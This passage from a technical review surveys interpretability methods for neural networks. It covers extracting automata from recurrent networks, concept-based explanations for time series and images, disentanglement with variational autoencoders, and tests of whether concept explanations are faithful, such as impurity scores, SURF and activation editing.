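Researchers had been extracting states from recurrent networks for almost 30 years before MEME. They usually wanted a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. For example, an automaton with two states can track whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far by switching state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0.

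*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to extract such an automaton. The method starts from the network's initial hidden state, records the hidden state that follows each possible input, and repeats. It treats hidden states that cannot be told apart as the same state of the automaton.

The clustering approach goes back to Giles and colleagues in 1991, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). It worked very well on networks trained on simple artificial languages. This has a theoretical basis, since Casey proved in 1996 that if a network robustly learns a language that a finite automaton can recognise, its hidden states must be organised in a way that corresponds to that automaton. No such guarantee applies to hospital records, and k-means set to find three clusters will return three even if the hidden states form one continuous cloud.

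Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that extracting an automaton worked better if the network kept training after it had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed its hidden states.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) describes a method that queries the network instead of clustering, and corrects the automaton when the two disagree. When a small automaton could describe the network, the extracted automaton generally agreed with the network over 99% of the time. The disagreements can also expose incorrect patterns the network has learned. MEME uses only the training data, but Kazhdan and colleagues propose adding queries in future work.

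MEME extends this tradition to handle several continuous measurements at once. A transition table can cover a few symbols but not every possible combination of heart rate and blood pressure, so MEME replaces the table with classifiers. Kazhdan and colleagues believed they were the first to extract models from recurrent networks for such data.

Later work handles continuous inputs in other ways. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents automata that accept infinitely many possible inputs. In *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* (2024), Gupta, Qureshi and Longo convert a single measured variable into three, five or seven symbols before training the network, then cluster its hidden states with k-means. Their best reported fidelity was only 58.5% on a two-class task, where random guessing would give 50%. MEME did much better on its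 own tasks, but the gap shows that clustering hidden states does not guarantee a good approximation.

### Later concept methods for time series

More recent methods try to show which patterns a network detects in a signal. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) studies convolutional networks, whose filters run along the signal. ECLAD-ts combines activations from several layers into one list of numbers for each time step and clusters these lists with k-means. Each cluster is a concept, and highlighting its time steps on the original signal shows what it looks like. A separate score estimates how strongly each concept affects the predictions.

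ECLAD-ts was tested on artificial signals with known patterns planted in them. In one test, a bump in the signal distinguished the two classes. The network classified every validation example correctly, but ECLAD-ts indicated that it relied mainly on stretches of uninterrupted background instead of the bump. MEME's experiments had no comparable check, because nobody knew in advance which states the networks should contain. However, ECLAD-ts does not show how concepts follow one another or combine. Its importance scores also rely on gradients, so they may share the weaknesses of other feature importance methods.

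*CENDRe* (2026) addresses two other limits of this kind of method. It can find concepts in a signal's frequencies as well as in its shape over time, which is useful for detecting faults in machine bearings. It also chooses the number of concepts automatically, whereas Holzapfel et al. and Kazhdan et al. chose it by inspecting the results.

Other researchers build the concepts into a new model. ConceptTime, the model in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), divides a signal into segments, assigns each a concept without human annotations and classifies the signal from the sequence of concepts. Two segments with similar shapes can receive different concepts if different signals came before them, so ConceptTime keeps some of the history that MEME loses when it reduces a hidden state to a cluster.

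STELLE, introduced in *Guided by Stars* (2025), gives its concepts exact meanings by writing them as logical formulas about time. Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, gives the example of a formula that requires a signal to exceed 2 at least once between steps 15 and 25. Such a formula could state that a patient's oxygen level fell below 90% at some point in the last six hours, which is far more specific than "sick". But STELLE is a new classifier, so like a concept bottleneck model, it cannot explain a network that a hospital already uses.

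## The 2021 comparison with disentanglement, and later tests of faithfulness

Disentanglement learning is meant to avoid the human annotation that CME and concept bottleneck models need. It assumes that a few underlying factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate each image, and trains a model to recover them. In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same images.

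### Variational autoencoders

Many disentanglement methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image *x* into a short list of latent variables *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The encoder gives a probability distribution *q(z|x)* instead of exact values. Training maximises:

E[log *p(x|z)*] − D_KL(*q(z|x)* ‖ *p(z)*)

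The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from a simple, fixed distribution *p(z)*.

This objective doesn't require each latent variable to correspond to a factor that a person would recognise. For example, a VAE could store the sum and difference of a shape's horizontal and vertical positions and rebuild the image just as well as if it had stored the two positions. Kazhdan and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Francesco Locatello and others that, without supervision, a VAE has infinitely many solutions of this kind.

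Weak supervision narrows the choice. In the version Kazhdan and colleagues tested, the model receives pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, such as the same heart in two positions. It encodes both images, finds the latent variables that differ least between them, and replaces each of those with its average over the pair. It then reconstructs both images. If one variable mixed size with position, averaging it would lose some of the difference in position and make the reconstruction worse, so training favours variables that encode size and position separately.

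Kazhdan and colleagues argue that the factors in weakly supervised disentanglement are really concepts. A person who labels images rarely knows the process that generated them, so the labels record the factors as that person perceives them. This is a sensible reason to compare the two fields, but the experiments do not test the argument. They use computer-generated images labelled with the settings used to generate them, so perceived and true factors cannot differ.

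### How many annotations the methods need

The experiments used the reduced dSprites set from the 2020 paper and 14,000 shapes3D images of an object in a coloured room. Six concepts vary in the shapes3D images: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Kazhdan and colleagues used gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, to read concepts from the autoencoders' latent variables and from CME's hidden activations. They also gave the CBM a separate group of outputs for each concept so that it could handle concepts with several values.

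The first experiment varied the number of annotated images. CBMs and weakly supervised autoencoders both needed annotations on almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. For comparison, random guessing would average about 15% on dSprites and 21% on shapes3D, since most of these concepts have many values. The CBMs did better overall, probably because their training directly rewards correct concept predictions.

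CME was not part of this experiment, because its concept accuracy depends heavily on the network's task. The results therefore show that the other two methods need many annotations, but not how many CME would need to match them.

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs and found that the early assumption of fully annotated data rarely holds in practice. Researchers now often get labels from vision-language models, which can match images to written descriptions, or use methods that discover concepts without labels.

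Other methods annotate a small share of the data and spread the labels to the rest, as CME did on simple shapes. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives each unannotated image a weighted average of the labels of its nearest annotated neighbours. It also compares each concept with regions of the image, to discourage the model from predicting the concept from irrelevant features. With 10% of the data labelled, concept accuracy across four datasets averaged 2.44% below that of the best fully supervised model, and task accuracy averaged 3.93% below. These results cannot be compared directly with the 40% from 2021, because the concepts here were yes/no attributes, which are easier to guess. Like a CBM, the method cannot explain an existing network.

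### What a network can discard

The second experiment gave CME 500 annotated images and asked how well it could recover concepts from networks trained on three different tasks. On dSprites, the first task was to name the shape and the second was to say whether the shape was a heart. The third combined shape and size using XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds:

| | Three smaller sizes | Three larger sizes |
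|---|---|---|
| Heart | yes | no |
| Square or ellipse | no | yes |

CME's extracted models had high task accuracy on all three tasks, but their concept accuracy fell as the answer depended less on the exact concept values.

In the XOR task, for example, a network has to distinguish hearts from other shapes and large objects from small ones, but not squares from ellipses or the largest size from the second largest. If the network keeps only the information it needs, a classifier reading its activations would identify every heart but guess between squares and ellipses, for a shape accuracy of 67%. It would distinguish large objects from small ones but guess among the three sizes in each group, for a size accuracy of 33%. An extracted model could still solve the task perfectly.

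The network can discard even more in its later layers, because it no longer needs either condition once it has combined them. Half of the hearts and half of the other shapes have the answer "yes", so the answer alone gives no information about the shape. The same is true of size. In the 2020 shape task, by contrast, the answer was the shape itself.

Whether low concept accuracy is a problem depends on what CME is used for. If it is used to show what a network encodes, CME should fail to find the exact size in a network that has discarded that information. If it is used to label images with little manual work, the same failure is a defect, and a researcher would do better to start from a network trained on a broader task. Kazhdan and colleagues list the dependence on the task as a limitation, which fits labelling better than showing what a network encodes.

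Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because 500 annotations may be too few to find information that the network has kept. Kazhdan and colleagues compared CME with a CBM trained on all the annotations, so the gap between them reflects both fewer labels and discarded information. Training CME's classifiers on all the annotations as well would have helped separate the two effects. If accuracy on exact size had still been low, that would have meant the network had probably discarded the exact size.

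### Loud and quiet concepts

The third experiment was about loudness, Kazhdan and colleagues' term for how much a concept changes the pixels. A VAE is trained to reconstruct images, so it reduces its error most by first learning the concepts that affect many pixels.

They tested this with two versions of dSprites that had the same concepts and the same number of values for each. In the first, the shape's position along each axis was 0, 10, 20 or 30. In the second, it was 0, 1, 2 or 3, so moving the shape changed far fewer pixels. The weakly supervised autoencoder learned the other three concepts (shape, size and rotation) much less well in the first version. The CBM was much less affected.

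Kazhdan and colleagues also added a colour concept with two values and varied how much the two colours differed. One was green, and the other was purple, blue or turquoise. With the red, green and blue channels each scaled from 0 to 1, the squared difference from green is 3 for purple, 2 for blue and about 0.7 for turquoise. How well the models learned the colour concept depended strongly on the pair of colours.

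They warn that this bias could affect fairness, particularly where colour is involved. For example, an autoencoder trained on photographs of people might capture differences in background long before differences in skin tone. But the experiments used only simple shapes and did not measure unfair decisions.

### Concepts that carry extra information

The 2021 experiments evaluated concepts mainly by accuracy, which does not show whether a concept's score also contains other information. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues including Kazhdan, Jamnik and Weller, provides two measures of this impurity.

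The first, the oracle impurity score, measures how well a model's score for one concept predicts the true value of every other concept. Because real concepts are often correlated, it compares this with how well the first concept's true value predicts the others. The second measure detects extra information spread across several concepts.

In one test they built scores for five yes/no concepts by hand. In the pure version, a concept that was present received a random score between 0.95 and 1. In the impure version, they split that range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. A score of 0.97 still meant "present", but one could also tell from it whether each of the other four was present. Absent concepts were treated the same way, with scores from 0 to 0.05. The oracle impurity score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, while a standard disentanglement measure, the mutual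 information gap, was 99.93% for both versions.

They also trained a CBM on dSprites images that usually had a background colour specific to their class. On images without this clue, it still predicted the concepts accurately but did badly at the task, and its concept scores were less pure by both measures. The scores had apparently also encoded the background colour. Concept whitening, which is trained with human concept labels, was at least as impure as some methods trained without them, so such labels did not guarantee purity either.

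CME passes only the predicted value of each concept to *q*, so extra information cannot leak through the decimals of a score. Its mistakes can still carry extra information. For example, if its shape classifier mislabels large squares, but not small ones, as "ellipse", that label also gives some information about size.

### Random concepts with good accuracy

A model's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are the right ones if meaningless concepts can also support accurate predictions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether they can, using models that, like CME, predict concepts from a frozen network's activations and then predict the answer from the concepts. They replaced the concepts with random weighted sums of the activations. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with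 the number of random sums and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models of the same size with random sums.

This is because the original activations can be recovered from enough random weighted sums of them. Suppose a network has two activations, *a* and *b*, and the random "concepts" are 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Adding the two gives 3*a*, so a classifier can recover *a*, then *b*, without using the concepts' supposed meanings. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible when the activations lie in a flat space of *m* dimensions, there are at least *m* random concepts, and no step irreversibly rounds the values.

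They then used Elements, a synthetic dataset with known shapes, colours and textures, to check the concepts directly. For the last column of the table, they replaced the trained final classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Guessing would score about 3%.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
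| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows show the risk of using labels from vision-language models, which are cheaper and now common. Grounding DINO's 85% is misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model can score well by rarely reporting them. Random errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training, whereas errors that follow a pattern in the network's activations do not.

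Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test CME, which differs in two ways. It uses human labels from the task's own data, as in the first row. It also passes on discrete values, so their proof of exact recovery does not apply, although 112 random yes/no values could still distinguish 200 bird species. Repeating CME's bird experiment with random concepts would show how much of its fidelity depends on what the concepts mean. The bird labels also have systematic errors, as with the black terns whose underparts are white.

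This study uses "faithful" more narrowly, to mean that the predicted concepts match the true ones. Even the perfect result in the first row does not show that the original network used those concepts.

### SURF

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) studied methods that discover concepts without labels and rate each concept's importance. They argue that earlier evaluations made these methods look better than they were by connecting the concepts to the output with a complicated model that the user never sees. MEME has a similar problem, because a reader cannot follow its neural transition functions.

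Their measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation contains. For each class, it multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by that concept's importance for the class, then adds up the results to get a score. It then compares all the class scores with the network's own, both directly and after converting them into probabilities. The probability error runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap.

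They checked SURF by comparing it with two earlier evaluations on three explanations of an image classifier. The first explanation was perfect because they built it from the network's final-layer weights. The table gives the probability error under each evaluation.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's evaluation | ConceptSHAP's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Perfect concepts, random importances | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
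| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's evaluation does not use the importances, so it could not detect that they were random. ConceptSHAP's evaluation, which trains an extra network, gave the fully random explanation the best score.

Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven methods, using five concepts per class. On object recognition, the lowest probability error was 0.195, for a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations with a few active features. ICE had an error of 0.628 even though its top class matched the network's on 98.9% of images. The CME paper's fidelity measure also compares only the top class, so it could miss similar errors.

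SURF does not transfer directly to CME or MEME, and Kumar and Ahuja tested neither. SURF applies to a network's final linear layer and needs importance scores, while CME reads several layers and often uses a decision tree. SURF is stricter than fidelity, but it still compares outputs and does not test the effect of changing a concept inside the network.

### Editing concepts inside a trained network

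Classifiers like CME's, which predict a property from a network's activations, are called probes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point as the woodpecker example, that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of an image, to count simple shapes. They copied activations between images with different counts to see whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the same patches, yet swapping their activations could change the answer.

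This suggests a risk for CME, which keeps whichever layer best predicts a concept. For the object patches, that rule would select activations that have no effect on the answer. The study covered one small network and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, came closer to the test that CME lacks. They trained a probe on a frozen network's activations *z* and chose desired concept values *c′*. They then looked for new activations *z′* that minimised:

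λ × (error of the probe's prediction from *z′*, compared with *c′*) + distance between *z* and *z′*

The edited activations therefore match the desired concepts while staying close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between these two aims. Running the rest of the network on *z′* shows whether its answer improves when the concepts are correct.

The edits helped on animal photographs. But every animal of a species had the same concept labels, so correcting the concepts also moved the activations towards the right species, much as in CME's bird experiment. On chest x-rays, where the labels came from individual radiology reports, the edits did not help. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on those concepts. The probes may also have been too weak to guide the edits. They averaged 0.74 on the x-rays and 0.99 on the animals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing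 and 1 is perfect. Further training made the x-ray network respond to edits, but it also changed the network being explained.

Erasing concepts can also show how they combine. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a classifier's prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For one image of a ship, keeping "harbour" alone preserved the prediction. Unlike a ranked list of concepts, these sets can show that a prediction changes only when two concepts are removed together.

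However, the results depend heavily on how concepts are erased and how sets of them are searched for. For correctly classified cars, the average number of sets whose removal changed the prediction ranged from 3 to about 1,600 per image across methods. The concepts also came from CLIP's text descriptions instead of human labels. Kumar and Ahuja object more generally to deletion tests because removing a concept may disturb others or produce activations that no real image would, and a network can behave unpredictably on those.

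A failed edit is also hard to interpret. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared an image with a copy that lacked one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. They replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, layer by layer. This removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but often failed to in later layers because the cue's influence had already spread to other parts of the network. Researchers who edit a concept only in the layer that CME selects could therefore miss its effect, and would need to try earlier layers as well.
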